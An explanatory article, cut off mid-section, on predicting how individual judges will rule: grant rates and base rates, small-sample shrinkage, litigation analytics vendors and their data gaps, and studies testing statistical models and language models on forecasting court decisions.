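# Predicting how individual judges and officials will decide: uses, harms and rules

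## What does it mean to predict how a particular judge or official will decide?

Judge analytics means using a named judge's past cases to produce statistics about that judge's decisions or to predict the next one. Lawyers are the main customers. Researchers, journalists and people who bet on court rulings use similar methods, and some of them study other decision-makers, such as patent examiners and sports referees. The work depends on public court records and has become much easier as courts have put them online.

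Suppose a company faces a patent suit in the federal trial court in Massachusetts. Its lawyer has filed a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end all or part of the suit early, without a trial. The case is before Judge Denise Casper, and the lawyer wants to know how often she grants such motions. *Motions to Dismiss in Patent Cases in Massachusetts District Court*, by the vendor LegalMetric, lists 330 contested decisions from September 2000 to July 2025. Judge Casper made nine of them, granting one motion in part and none in full. LegalMetric counts a partial grant as half a win, so her rate is 5.6%. The rate is 64.7% for Judge George O'Toole of the same court, based on 17 decisions, and 38.9% for the whole court.

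The 5.6% is a grant rate, the share of requests of a given kind that a decision-maker has granted. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs overall, which is also how often someone who always guessed that outcome would be right. In Massachusetts, 229 of the 330 motions were not granted in full, so a lawyer who always guessed "not granted in full" would have been right 69% of the time. A prediction has to beat that figure to be worth paying for. Some vendors show a comparison with overall rates. Trellis' *What types of judge analytics are available* describes a screen that sets each judge's grant rate beside the county and state averages.

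A profile is the set of statistics or the trained computer model that describes one decision-maker. Litigation analytics is the wider commercial field. Thomson Reuters' *Use Litigation Analytics* offers figures on lawyers, courts, damages and types of case as well as judges.

Grant rates also depend on case mix, the kinds of cases a decision-maker receives. A judge who hears weak motions will deny most of them, so the rate reflects the motions as much as the judge. Jena McGill, a Canadian law professor, warns in National Magazine's *Forecasting the Supreme Court's work* that a "naked statistic" is meaningless without such context. Sample size matters at least as much. Four of the 24 judges on the Massachusetts list have a rate of 100%, each based on a single decision. The seven judges with more than 25 decisions all fall between 29.6% and 44.4%, a much narrower range than the one the lawyer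 in the example started with.

### Describing, predicting and acting

Debates about judge analytics often run together three activities: describing past decisions, predicting the next one, and acting on the prediction.

A description of a judge's past decisions can be checked against the court record. LegalMetric's count could contain mistakes, and the company warns that it does not correct cases that the official dockets misclassify. But anyone with the dockets could find and fix the mistakes.

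Prediction also requires assuming that the next decision will resemble the earlier ones in some specified way. Judge Patti Saris decided 27 of the Massachusetts motions, and the overall win rate was 37.0%. The rate was 23.7% in the 19 decisions up to the end of 2022 and 68.8% in the eight since then. All three figures are accurate, but they support quite different advice to a client. The counts alone cannot show whether the judge's approach, the law or the quality of the motions changed, or whether eight decisions are too few to show anything.

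Vendors tend to pass over this step. *Using Federal Analytics*, a vLex help page, tells lawyers that they can "predict the likelihood of winning a motion" from how past motions fared. Practitioners are more careful. In The Practice's *Data in the Court* (2022), Robert Ambrogi, a journalist who covers legal technology, notes that the tools cannot predict what a judge will do in a specific case. Wendy Butler Curtis of the law firm Orrick adds in the same piece that a judge's 70% denial rate doesn't account for how difficult the case at hand is or how good the argument is.

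More ambitious methods also take the case itself into account. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) does so in two steps. First, a language model reads a judge's past opinions and answers fourteen questions about the legal philosophy in each. The researchers score each answer −1, 0 or +1 and combine the scores into a profile of fourteen numbers, usually by averaging. They also tried giving recent opinions more weight, which is one way to address the problem posed by Judge Saris's record. A model then uses the profile to predict the judge's decision in a new case. The researchers withhold the judge's name and the side the judge took, so that the model cannot rely on what it already knows about a famous judge.

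Lawyers can act on a prediction in many ways, some of them ordinary. Thomson Reuters' *The importance of knowing your judge* describes a hypothetical judge who has ruled on 500 motions for summary judgment (requests to decide a case without a trial) and grants plaintiffs' motions less often than average. The lawyer reads the rulings that granted such motions and borrows the arguments that worked. In ABA Journal's *Top 5 most important judicial analytics metrics*, the founder of the vendor Gavelytics goes further. He suggests steering a client toward settlement if the judge's record in similar trials looks bad, and checking how often local lawyers have used a peremptory challenge against the judge, a right in some states to have a judge replaced early in a case. Lawyers at Orrick value the figures most for planning their time. The Massachusetts list shows why this is useful, since Judge Richard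 Stearns took 1.8 months on average to decide a motion and Judge O'Toole took 8.5.

Objections to judge analytics usually concern only one of these activities. *Markou on Judged in Advance* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) carries the abstract of an article by the legal scholar Christopher Markou, who argues that forecasts become "operationally prior to judgment" once people build them into case selection, settlement and strategy. In his view, law depends on people acting first and facing judgment later. This is mainly an objection to acting on forecasts, since a forecast that nobody uses doesn't change that order. Markou's argument would also seem to count against the much older practice of settling cases based on lawyers' guesses, unless the scale or apparent precision of the new forecasts makes the difference.

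### How cases reach judges, and why the records are public

How a lawyer can use a judge's profile depends on how the court assigns cases. Many courts assign them randomly. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma's *Case Assignment and Numbering* describes an automated system that draws a judge when a new case arrives, so nobody knows who the judge will be before filing. Random assignment stops judges from taking the cases they want and parties from choosing their judge (Macfarlane, 2024). It also gives judges in the same pool a similar mix of cases over time, so a lasting gap between their grant rates is more likely to reflect differences between the judges.

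Other courts assign cases by specialism. Paddon (1920), in *The Inferior Criminal Courts of New York City*, described magistrates who rotated through the ordinary district courts while four others shared the Women's Court, which dealt mostly with prostitution. Comparing the two groups' conviction rates would have meant comparing different offences. The US Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024) instead supports random assignment and keeping federal trial judges as generalists, partly to deter judge shopping, which means trying to get a case before a particular judge.

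Cases may also reach a judge through the place of filing. Until July 2022 every patent case filed in Waco, Texas, went automatically to Judge Alan Albright, according to the Southeast Texas Record's *Chief Judge of the Western District of Texas Ends Automatic Assignment* (2022). The chief judge then ordered random assignment among twelve judges. Plaintiffs could previously consult a judge's profile before choosing that judge. Now the profile becomes useful only after the draw, when it can inform only choices about arguments, timing and settlement.

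The decisions in a judge's profile include rulings on motions, which are requests for a ruling within a case. A single lawsuit may produce many. Appeals ask a higher court to review a ruling for error, so analysts can compute how often higher courts reverse a given judge. Most of these decisions are publicly recorded. The Federal Bar Association's *Understanding the Federal Courts* (2019) notes that dockets and case files are available online through PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system. State court records are patchier, since many rulings survive only as a brief minute entry or a scanned page.

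Courts publish their decisions because openness lets the public check their work. *Judging by the Numbers* (McGill and Salyzyn, 2021), a study of judge analytics, recounts that the Supreme Court of Canada has repeatedly adopted Jeremy Bentham's phrase that publicity is "the very soul of justice". Judicial independence protects a judge's freedom to rule without fear of reprisal or hope of reward. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee explains in an article for the public that federal judges have lifetime tenure so that they are not beholden to politics, parties, outside interests or public pressure. This independence has never exempted judges from criticism. Detailed personal statistics help the public check judges but could also be used to pressure them.

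### Do rules decide cases, or do judges?

Legal theorists have long debated whether knowing who the judge is should help to predict a ruling. Formalists hold that a judge finds the rule, applies it to the facts and reaches the result that any competent colleague would reach. Legal realists, whose movement flourished in the United States in the 1920s and 1930s, reply that rules often allow more than one result, so the ruling can depend on who decides. The caricature of realism is that justice depends on what the judge ate for breakfast. Most lawyers take a position between formalism and realism.

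If formalists are right, knowing who the judge is adds nothing to a prediction based on the facts and the law. Early statistical studies disagreed on this point. Eliot (2020), in *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning*, traces the US Supreme Court studies back to 1957, when the scholar Fred Kort gave numerical values to the facts of some decided cases and used them to predict the rest. Twenty-five justices had served over the period, and Kort found that the turnover made no decisive difference. Within a few years, other researchers had concluded that predictions should be made for individual justices rather than for the Court as a whole. Many later models still leave the judge out. *The Judge Variable* (2025) argues against that practice and treats differences between judges, which others see as flaws to remove, as stable and measurable.

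Evidence from a Texas bail court suggests that each side is partly right. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 cases before 21 magistrates in Harris County, which includes Houston. The magistrates decided whether a defendant could go free on a personal bond, without first paying bail, and refused in 82.5% of cases. The researchers found that short rules made up of yes-or-no questions, about matters such as age and earlier warrants, reproduced most of each magistrate's decisions, but that the rules differed between magistrates. Similar cases received the same ruling 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided them, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did.

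A formalist could object that cases that look alike in the data may differ in court. When the researchers read a sample of the rulings that no simple rule could explain, they found that the causes were data errors, charges in other counties and details missing from the records. But missing details should also make a single magistrate look inconsistent, so they do not readily explain why magistrates agree with each other so much less than with themselves. On this evidence, magistrates follow rules, but the rules differ from one magistrate to another.

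Even a committed legal realist would not offer a judge a prediction of the judge's own decision as a reason for it. Eliot quotes an imaginary lawyer who has noticed that a judge favours plaintiffs 84% of the time after breakfast at McDonald's. The lawyer argues that the plaintiff must win because the judge ate there that morning. The statistic might be sound and very useful to a client deciding whether to settle, but it is worthless as a legal argument because it gives the judge no reason to think the plaintiff is in the right.

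### Who is profiled, by whom, and what has changed

Judges are the most familiar subjects of prediction, but the same techniques work on anyone who makes many similar decisions on the record, including patent examiners, regulators and sports referees. Arbitrators, who decide disputes privately in place of a court, are a special case because the parties are supposed to choose them. The Practice describes two organisations that help parties choose: ArbiLex, which applies predictive models, and Arbitrator Intelligence, which gathers users' feedback and had information on more than 800 arbitrators. Using a profile to pick an arbitrator is ordinary diligence, but random assignment exists to prevent parties from picking a judge that way.

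Litigants and their lawyers use these predictions to try to win or settle well. Insurers use them to price risk, as do litigation funders, who pay for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. Journalists and researchers use them to look for unequal treatment, and bettors use them to seek an edge over the market.

Lawyers have long traded this sort of knowledge. In *From War Stories to Judge Analytics*, Judge Schlegel recalls phoning friends or emailing the whole firm before a hearing, while still in practice, to learn a judge's temperament and quirks. Thomson Reuters fairly dismisses such anecdotes as a small sample, but a profile sold commercially may rest on nine decisions. Counting outcomes can also correct a judge's reputation. Judge Albright, in Waco, had become the most popular judge in the country for patent owners to file before, yet Law360's *How Did Litigants Fare In Judge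 Albright's 55 Patent Trials?* reports a near-even split between patent owners and the companies they accused, which surprised many attorneys. The count leaves out cases that were settled or dropped before trial, so it does not show that patent owners were wrong to file there.

According to McGill and Salyzyn, what is new is the speed and ease of prediction. Their example is the Canadian scholar Sean Rehaag, whose 2012 study of 23,000 refugee applications took hundreds of hours, much of it spent reading and coding by hand. For a second study in 2018, he adapted another academic's computer code to do that part with far less labour. Easier computation also makes the knowledge available beyond the people who know whom to phone. When a company then sells the result, the advantage passes to those who can pay, and Ambrogi worries that small firms and people without a lawyer will fall further behind.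 Word of mouth was hardly fairer to them, since a newcomer or a litigant without a lawyer had no firm to email. For the judge, the change is that an outsider can now get a numerical assessment in minutes, whereas such assessments used to circulate as gossip among local lawyers.

In 2019 France made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. In the United States, companies openly sell profiles that do this, and law firms buy them to prepare cases.

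## What do litigation analytics companies sell, and how are the products built?

The American litigation analytics industry grew out of a project at Stanford. In 2006 Mark Lemley, a law professor there, wanted to know the best place to file a patent case but could not find even basic figures, according to LexisNexis' *Behind the Scenes with Lex Machina*. Technology companies wanted the figures too, because many were settling patent suits they considered abusive or losing them in a Texas court they considered hostile. The companies contributed $3 million, and Lemley's group built a database of all US patent cases filed since 2000. In 2010 the project left the university and became a company, Lex Machina.

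Artificial Lawyer's *The Lex Machina Story* (2017) describes two early obstacles that still shape the business. Existing language software could not reliably identify what "dismiss" meant in a particular document or who had written a motion, so Lex Machina had to write its own. The company also needed court documents, but PACER charges for them, and it would have had to buy tens of millions of dollars' worth. LexisNexis, a large legal publisher that already held many millions of court documents, bought Lex Machina in November 2015. In LexisNexis's announcement (2015), Lex Machina's chief executive said that only a lack of access to content had kept the company out of other areas of law.

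Ravel Law launched statistics on individual judges in 2015. LexisNexis bought the company in June 2017 and relaunched Ravel's judge tools as Context, according to Robert Ambrogi's blog, LawSites (2018). Thomson Reuters, the other big legal publisher, already offered docket statistics in its research service, Westlaw Edge. Within two months of Context's launch, it added a tool that lists the cases a judge cites most on a given topic (Ambrogi, 2019, *Westlaw Edge Gets New Precedent Analytics*). Gavelytics, an independent firm that had started with state judges, shut down, and another startup, Pre/Dicta, bought its data in January 2023.

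### Who is selling what in 2026

Lex Machina covers nearly every federal civil case, more than 3.7 million by the company's count, according to LawSites' *With Latest Additions, Lex Machina's Legal Analytics Now Cover Every Federal District* (2024). The company left out prisoners' petitions because it judged them commercially irrelevant to law firms and corporations, so researchers studying how a judge treats prisoners need another source. LexisNexis claims in *Get the Big Analytics Picture* to cover more than 1,300 state trial courts, but only a little over 100 of them come with outcomes such as grant rates. For the rest, subscribers can see how many cases a judge has handled, if the court discloses it, but not how those cases ended.

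Trellis concentrates on state trial courts and claims to have 2.5 billion records from more than 3,500 courts in 45 states, according to a July 2026 press release (Trellis, 2026). Thomson Reuters sells its judge statistics inside Westlaw. Among the younger companies, Pre/Dicta added forecasts of appeals in August 2025, and Bench IQ announced $5.3 million in new funding the same month.

The products differ most in what information they take from the court record. Pre/Dicta's launch release, *How Will a Federal Judge Rule on Your Motion to Dismiss?*, uses the example of a lawsuit Elon Musk faced in 2022, in a federal court in California, over tweets about his planned purchase of Twitter. Two judges there, Michael Fitzgerald and Cormac Carney, each denied 55% of motions to dismiss in securities cases. Lex Machina and Trellis mainly count past rulings, and by that measure the two judges look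 the same.

Context analyzes the language of judges' opinions. For more than 100 types of motion, a lawyer can see how a judge has ruled, which earlier cases the judge relied on and which passages the judge took from them. If Fitzgerald and Carney relied on quite different precedents, Musk's lawyers would write a different brief for each. The method also works for appeal judges, who do not rule on trial motions and so have no grant rates for them. However, a judge may cite a case often only because it binds the court or because lawyers keep raising it.

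A lawyer types a docket number into Pre/Dicta and receives a forecast. According to Dewey B Strategic's *Pre/Dicta Adds 3 New Motion Outcome Predictions and Doppelganger AI Capability* (2023), the software does not read the complaint or consider the facts or defences. The company suggested that the difference between the two judges might be explained by Musk's fame, or by his lawyers having attended the same law school as they did. Its founder, Dan Rabinowitz, maintains in LawSites' *Litigation Prediction Platform Pre/Dicta Expands into New Motion Types and Case Timelines* (2023) that the parties, lawyers and judge correlate with outcomes more strongly than the law and the facts do. If that is true, it is uncomfortable for the courts, but it may also reflect how hard it is to turn legal merit into data.

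Generative AI has mostly changed how lawyers get at these records. Lex Machina now has an assistant, Protégé, that accepts questions in ordinary language, according to LexisNexis. In December 2025 Thomson Reuters introduced Know Your Judge, which its *CoCounsel Legal Monthly Insider* (2025) describes as a concise summary of a judge's tendencies and "judicial philosophy", drawn from past rulings, fact patterns and cited precedents. Trellis has opened its data to general-purpose chatbots. Anthropic's *Trellis* page lists tools that let Claude, the company's AI model, search for judges and fetch a judge's profile, and Trellis launched an equivalent for ChatGPT in July 2026. Summaries are easier to read than tables, but they make it easier to forget that a phrase like "tends to deny" may describe 300 decisions or three.

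Bench IQ uses language models on material that older products mostly miss. LawSites' *Bench IQ, AI Startup Led by Former ROSS Cofounder* (2025) reports that the company analyses rulings judges give orally from the bench as well as written ones, and that it counts four of the five top-ranked US law firms among its customers. Its coverage is narrow so far. Legaltech Hub's *Bench IQ* describes a focus on restructuring and commercial bankruptcy in the largest jurisdictions for such cases, with other judges available on request.

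### From court record to grant rate

Producing a grant rate takes four steps, and the last, the arithmetic, is easy. The company first collects dockets, the courts' running lists of what has happened in each case, along with the documents themselves. Federal records are in one system, PACER, but its fees lead vendors to buy selectively. State records are spread across thousands of courthouses. Nicole Clark, who was running Trellis when she wrote *Forecasting the Forecasters* (2022), notes that each county catalogues and publishes them in its own way.

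The companies next identify the judge in each case. Federal dockets usually make this clear. In state courts, several judges may handle one case at different stages, so the judge named on the docket may not have ruled on the motion in question. Chuan Qin, who leads Lex Machina's state court products, says in LexisNexis' *State Court Litigation Analytics* (2025) that reviewers read the documents to establish who presided at trial. Companies also need to match different versions of the same name, because judges and lawyers change their names, clerks misspell them and law firms merge. Otherwise, one person's or firm's record is split into several shorter ones.

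The company then labels each outcome. One order may grant some motions and deny others, while its docket entry is only a dozen words long. Jurors fill in verdict forms by hand, and text-recognition software still misreads their ticks and notes. Lex Machina therefore has analysts with legal training check judgments and verdicts. Its customers can also open the underlying documents to check the labels and trace a disputed figure to particular rulings.

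A company can divide grants by decisions only after that, and the choice of category still matters. Clark reports that Judge Kevin Brazile of the Los Angeles County Superior Court granted 43% of demurrers (California's version of the motion to dismiss) in labour and employment disputes and 85% in property disputes. These figures do not establish her conclusion that he favours plaintiffs in labour and employment disputes and defendants in property disputes, because demurrers in property cases may simply be stronger. Comparing his rulings with his colleagues' rulings on the same types of case would test this.

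She also reports that he dismissed 233 of 290 wrongful termination cases. The label "dismissed" is misleading because a plaintiff who settles normally asks the court to dismiss the suit. Some of these dismissals may well have been good results for the employee.

### Correcting for small samples

Suppose a judge has granted 9 of 12 motions, or 75%, in a court where the average is 40%. The judge's chance of granting the next one is probably below 75%, because luck can have a large effect on a rate based on only 12 decisions. If 200 judges each had a true rate of exactly 40% and decided 12 motions, about three of them would still grant nine or more. Those three would stand out on any ranking, and lawyers would notice them first.

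Statisticians deal with this by blending the judge's record with the court's average, a technique they call shrinkage. Give the average the weight of 20 imaginary cases. At 40%, those cases contain 8 grants, which go in with the judge's real ones:

(9 + 8) / (12 + 20) = 17 / 32 ≈ 53%

The judge's estimated grant rate is still higher than the court's, but by 13 points instead of 35. The imaginary decisions matter less as real ones accumulate. A judge who had granted 90 of 120 motions, also 75%, would have an estimated rate of 98/140, or 70%.

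The analyst chooses the weight of 20, and the choice should depend on how much judges' true rates differ. In the usual mathematical model, 20 is the right weight if those rates typically lie about 11 percentage points from the 40% average. If the typical distance were 20 points, the right weight would be 5 and the estimate for the same judge would be 65%. If it were 5 points, the weight would be 95 and the estimate 44%. An analyst can estimate the typical distance from judges with long records, because chance has little effect on their rates.

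A weight of 20 changes the Massachusetts patent figures a lot. Judge Casper's rate of 5.6% on nine motions becomes 29%, and Judge O'Toole's 64.7% on 17 becomes 51%. The four judges with 100% on a single ruling drop to 42%, a little above the court's 38.9%. The correction makes a judge who really is unusual look more ordinary until the record grows, and it does not adjust for case mix. Still, across a whole court, the corrected rates will be closer to the truth than the raw ones. Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Edge* and Trellis both advertise a comparison of each judge with the court average, but lawyers have to estimate for themselves how to combine the two numbers.

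### Training a model to forecast a ruling

A grant rate reflects nothing about the case at hand except its category. To account for more than that, a developer builds a table in which each row is a past case. The columns hold facts known before the ruling, such as the judge, the court, the type of claim, the kind of party on each side and the law firms, and one more column holds the outcome. Software then searches for combinations of columns that tend to go with a grant. The developer should check the result on cases held back from the training, and can then enter a new case and get a probability.

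Pre/Dicta says its dataset covers 15 million federal cases, with 50 to 100 data points for each, LawSites reported in August 2025. For judges, these include education, political affiliation, net worth and location. Rabinowitz declined to give the full list when the product launched. In a demonstration described in LawSites' *New Judicial Analytics Product Predicts Motion Outcomes with Claimed 86.7% Accuracy* (2022), the software's explanation for one forecast was that female judges are more likely to grant a motion when a boutique firm represents the plaintiff. The company has claimed between 85% and 86.7% accuracy on motions to dismiss, but these figures mean little unless we know how often judges grant such motions.

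For a judge with few rulings, Pre/Dicta's model draws on the rulings of judges with similar backgrounds, whom Rabinowitz calls doppelgangers. This is related to shrinkage, which moves an estimate based on few rulings toward the court's average, but Pre/Dicta moves it toward judges who went to similar schools or have similar wealth. That works better than using the average only if judges with similar backgrounds tend to rule alike. Rabinowitz told LawSites in 2022 that accuracy fell by only three points for brand-new judges, while Foley & Lardner, a law firm summarising a later Axios article, gives 81% for new judges against 86% overall.

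Filtering the data narrowly brings back the small-sample problem. A company representative showed LawSites how to look only at Republican judges' rulings on motions to dismiss in cases where a solo practitioner represents the plaintiff and one of the ten largest law firms represents the defendant, a Fortune 500 retailer with a certain level of revenue. Even 15 million cases may include few that match every filter.

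Customers can also swap one law firm for another and see how the forecast changes. The demonstration compared Greenberg Traurig with Susman Godfrey, two prominent American firms. Customers could easily misread the change as the effect of hiring a different firm. Firms choose their cases and clients choose their firms, so a firm with a good record may have had better cases. A firm's presence can therefore be correlated with winning even if switching to that firm would not improve a client's chances.

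### What the data leave out

When parties settle before a judge rules on a motion, there is no ruling to count. Parties who expect to lose have the most reason to settle early, so the remaining rulings probably over-represent close cases. If lawyers settle because of a judge's profile, the profile also affects the data used for its next version. Missing settlements are an even clearer problem for products that estimate what a claim is worth. Predict.Law, a newcomer that values personal injury claims, draws on about 70% verdicts and 30% published settlements, according to its chief executive, Pat Wilburn, in Stanford Law School's *Predict.Law* (2026). Most settlements are confidential, and there is no reason to assume that the published ones are typical.

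Judges also make many decisions without writing much down. Ovbiagele of Bench IQ says they write opinions for only 3% of rulings. He uses that figure to sell a product, but nobody disputes that opinions are a small and unrepresentative part of a judge's work, since judges tend to write at length when a question is hard or new. A product that relies on opinions will therefore have little data on routine rulings. Published state trial court opinions are "few and far between", according to Above the Law's *Ambitious Effort to Digitize State Trial Court Records Provides Unprecedented Insight* (2022).

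Missing records matter most in state courts, because those courts handle 98% of US civil litigation by Trellis' figure. LexisNexis acknowledges that fewer than half of state docket sheets identify the judge or the lawyers, and that most state courts have not released case documents in bulk for commercial use. A profile of a state judge may therefore cover only the cases whose records name the judge.

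Even the federal data from PACER contain typing errors, wrong codes for the type of suit and missing changes of lawyer. In 2019 and 2020, law firm librarians compared the federal products by asking, among other questions, how many patent cases the firm Irell & Manella had handled before Judge Richard Andrews in Delaware since 2007. The question has one correct answer, but according to The Practice "no two vendors had the same answer". Legaltech Hub's *Litigation Analytics* attributes such differences to coverage, to the handling of missing or mislabelled entries, and to whether a product searches full documents or only the titles of docket entries. The vendors have cleaned and extended their data since those tests, but a careful lawyer would still run an important query on two products if the firm can afford both.

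### Prices and access

Basic judge statistics are available for less than $200 a month. Trellis' *What Are the Different Subscription Tiers?* lists a single-state plan with judge analytics at $199.95 a month or $1,999.95 a year, which is $70 a month more than the same plan without them. The cheapest plan, "Personal", costs $69.95 a month and includes judges' biographies but not their statistics. Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Legal Research* lists Westlaw Edge, which includes Litigation Analytics, from $107.25 a month. LexisNexis' *Start with a plan that suits your firm* offers new customers plans from $128 to $494 a month, compared with regular prices of $171 to $658. The most expensive plan adds case law from all 50 states and LexisNexis' docket service.

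Prices for the more ambitious products are harder to find. In 2018, LexisNexis would not tell LawSites what Context cost, and in 2022, Pre/Dicta would say only that it sold a monthly subscription with a set number of searches a year. Rabinowitz defended the pricing by saying that an accurate forecast could be worth millions of dollars to a client, which suggests that Pre/Dicta had large cases in mind.

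A solo lawyer with steady work in one state can therefore buy a judge's grant rates. Someone fighting an eviction without a lawyer could in theory pay for a month's access, but would have to know which motion to look up and how far to trust a rate based on a dozen rulings. Large firms have staff for this. Orrick, for instance, built the statistics into its own case management system, so each team receives them at the start of a case, with a link to explore them further.

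Ambrogi told The Practice in 2022 that the tools would stay expensive for a while because cleaning court data takes intensive human work. Language models can now do some of that work, which ought to help bring about the lower prices that McGill and Salyzyn predicted. But cheaper subscriptions would not give subscribers access to companies' private data. Wilburn estimates that a plaintiffs' firm may see 50 injury cases a month, while the big insurers hold records on hundreds of thousands or more, including what they paid to settle. Some plaintiffs' firms have asked Predict.Law to pool their own case histories, some going back 30 or 40 years, so that they can bargain on more equal terms.

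## How well can one person's decisions be predicted?

Whether any of these products is worth buying depends on how much more accurate its forecasts are than the base rate, the accuracy anyone can get for free by always predicting the usual outcome.

### Beating the obvious guess at the Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court picks its own cases and seldom takes one merely to endorse the ruling below, so the petitioner, the side that lost in the lower court, usually wins. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) puts the historical rate at 66% or more. *The Judge Variable*, by the French law professor Guillaume Zambrano, cites earlier work in which always guessing "reverse" was right 63% of the time. Someone who has read nothing about a case can use these rates as a starting point for predicting its outcome.

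Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, built the model that later researchers usually compare theirs with. It is a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, each a chain of questions about a case. For every decision from 1816 to 2015, the model could use only information from before that decision, as a real forecaster would have to. It correctly predicted 70.2% of 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of more than 240,000 individual votes. Over the past century it beat a simple guessing rule by nearly 5%. The gain is real, since the researchers favoured the rule by tuning it on the same decisions they used for scoring, but the rule alone would have achieved most of the model's accuracy.

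CourtCast, a model that analysed transcripts of the Court's hearings, also did only slightly better than always predicting a win for the petitioner would have done. It was right 70% of the time when petitioners were winning 68% of cases, according to ABA Journal's *Computer model uses SCOTUS arguments to predict outcomes*.

For years, groups of people were the strongest rivals to the models. Josh Blackman, one of the three researchers behind the 2016 model, also runs FantasySCOTUS, an online league whose players predict how each justice will vote. Its crowd got 83.05% of cases right in the term that began in October 2023 and 76.36% in the next, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). The later term had only 55 cases, so a difference of about four cases could change any single-term comparison by that much.

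In an early test, language models did about as well as random guessing. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on questions from hard cases on which the judges had disagreed. The models picked the winning side between 46% and 54% of the time. Their answers matched one another more often than they matched the courts' decisions.

Blackman writes in *Justice Alito* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that AI has "completely obliterated" his group's work, because an AI agent can now forecast a case more accurately than the old model could after hours of data entry. He gives no figures.

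In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on fifteen years of Supreme Court filings, hearings and decisions, then tested it on the term that began in October 2024, which the model had not seen. It predicted 82% of case outcomes correctly, against 76% for the FantasySCOTUS crowd, but only 74% of the justices' individual votes, against the crowd's 80%. Its lead on outcomes amounts to about three of the term's 55 cases, so Stiglitz urges some caution. Older models did about as well that term as they had before, so the cases were probably not unusually easy to predict.

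A method can predict case outcomes better than other methods but predict individual votes worse. Suppose a forecaster predicts eight of the nine justices' votes correctly in a case decided 5–4. If the justice they got wrong was in the majority, the forecast names the wrong winner despite being 89% correct on votes. Conversely, Feldman points out that always picking the petitioner will identify many winners without explaining anything about how a justice behaves.

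Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four general-purpose models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every case argued in the following term. Some of the forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but they concluded that the usual accuracy figures overstated the models' skill. Much of the success in predicting individual votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment, not from analysis of the case. The models also forecast too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

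In April 2026, Justice Sonia Sotomayor worried that successful AI forecasts meant the justices were not opening their minds to new ideas, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings 'shows we're way too predictable'*. The importance of ideological alignment partly supports her worry. But the models overestimated how often the justices split along ideological lines, which would not have happened if the justices were as set in their camps as she fears.

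### Forecasting a ruling or reading it back

Some published scores are far higher than these, often because the software's input reveals the outcome. Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride, whose argument Zambrano follows, distinguish forecasting an outcome, which uses only what someone could know before the judgment, from identifying it in a text that the court wrote after deciding.

Software can appear to predict a court's decisions when it is only recognizing the outcome from the wording of the rulings. Researchers trained software on 126,000 rulings of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court, and reported accuracy of 97% and, in a later version, 98.6%. But when the court rejects an appeal, it typically introduces the losing argument with the words "alors selon le moyen que", and when it overturns the ruling below, it writes "alors que". Software could use these phrases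 to identify the outcome without analysing the law. Zambrano suspects that such cues explain the scores, and this seems the most likely explanation.

A Brazilian study has this problem and a lopsided base rate. In *Predicting Brazilian court decisions*, Lage-Freitas, Allende-Cid and colleagues (2019) tried to predict whether three appeal judges would rule unanimously. Their system achieved an F1 score of 98.46%. (F1 runs from 0 to 100% and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.) But 2,229 of the 2,274 rulings were unanimous, so always guessing "unanimous" would have been right 98% of the time. To address this, the researchers repeated the test on 90 rulings, half of them unanimous, and the score fell to 76.94%.

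Their forecast of who would win the appeal looks better. It scored 79%, while the court had turned down 60% of appeals. But the software worked from case descriptions in the finished judgments, and a judge who has already decided may describe a case differently from the lawyer who filed it.

The data used to make a prediction can also reveal the answer in less obvious ways. *DRAssist* (2025), a paper on using language models to settle disputes, mentions an algorithm that correctly predicts 83% of individual Supreme Court justices' votes. It predicts each justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case. This is useful to scholars who study alliances on the Court, but a lawyer waiting for the ruling doesn't have the other eight votes.

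### What judges' surnames reveal

None of this isolates how much it helps to know who the judge is. *The Judge Variable* recounts a 2020 study that did, in which Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling trained a model to predict European Court of Human Rights decisions using only the surnames of the judges hearing each case. It predicted the outcome 65% of the time, against a base rate of 50%, since the data contained equal numbers of violations and non-violations. Models that read the text of the court's judgments have mostly scored between about 70% and 82%, so surnames alone seem to provide at least about half the improvement over the base rate that the text does.

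Judges' attitudes may explain less of this accuracy than they appear to, because the judges' surnames also reveal which country is being sued. The court always seats the judge elected for that country, and some countries lose far more often than others. The software would therefore score above 50% even if every judge thought alike. The parties also may not know the names in advance. Since the model treated each panel as a group, it could not show how any single judge tends to rule.

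### Thirteen French judges and a pooled rival

Zambrano's study is the most direct published test of whether a profile of one judge predicts decisions better than a model that ignores who the judge is. It covers appeals over where children will live after their parents separate. He chose the subject because judges have so much freedom in it. The French Civil Code lists matters that a judge may consider, such as the child's wishes or violence between the parents, but does not rank or weight them. Differences between judges should therefore be most likely to appear in these cases.

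The data consist of 18,937 rulings from 10,306 cases, one ruling for each child. A language model, Llama 3.3, extracted from each judgment what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted, any history of abuse or neglect, practical matters such as work, housing and distance from school, and the outcome. The child was to live with the mother in 67.3% of rulings, with the father in 22.3% and in a shared arrangement in 10.5%. Zambrano replaced the judges' names with code words to comply with French law.

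Zambrano trained a separate model for each of the 13 presiding judges who had made more than 300 rulings. He put the remaining 11,975 rulings, by many other judges, into one pooled model, which had 15 to 39 times as much data as the single-judge models. He used three standard algorithms (a random forest, XGBoost and a support vector classifier, or SVC) and ran each with two ways of balancing the outcomes in the training data. He held back a fifth of each model's rulings for testing.

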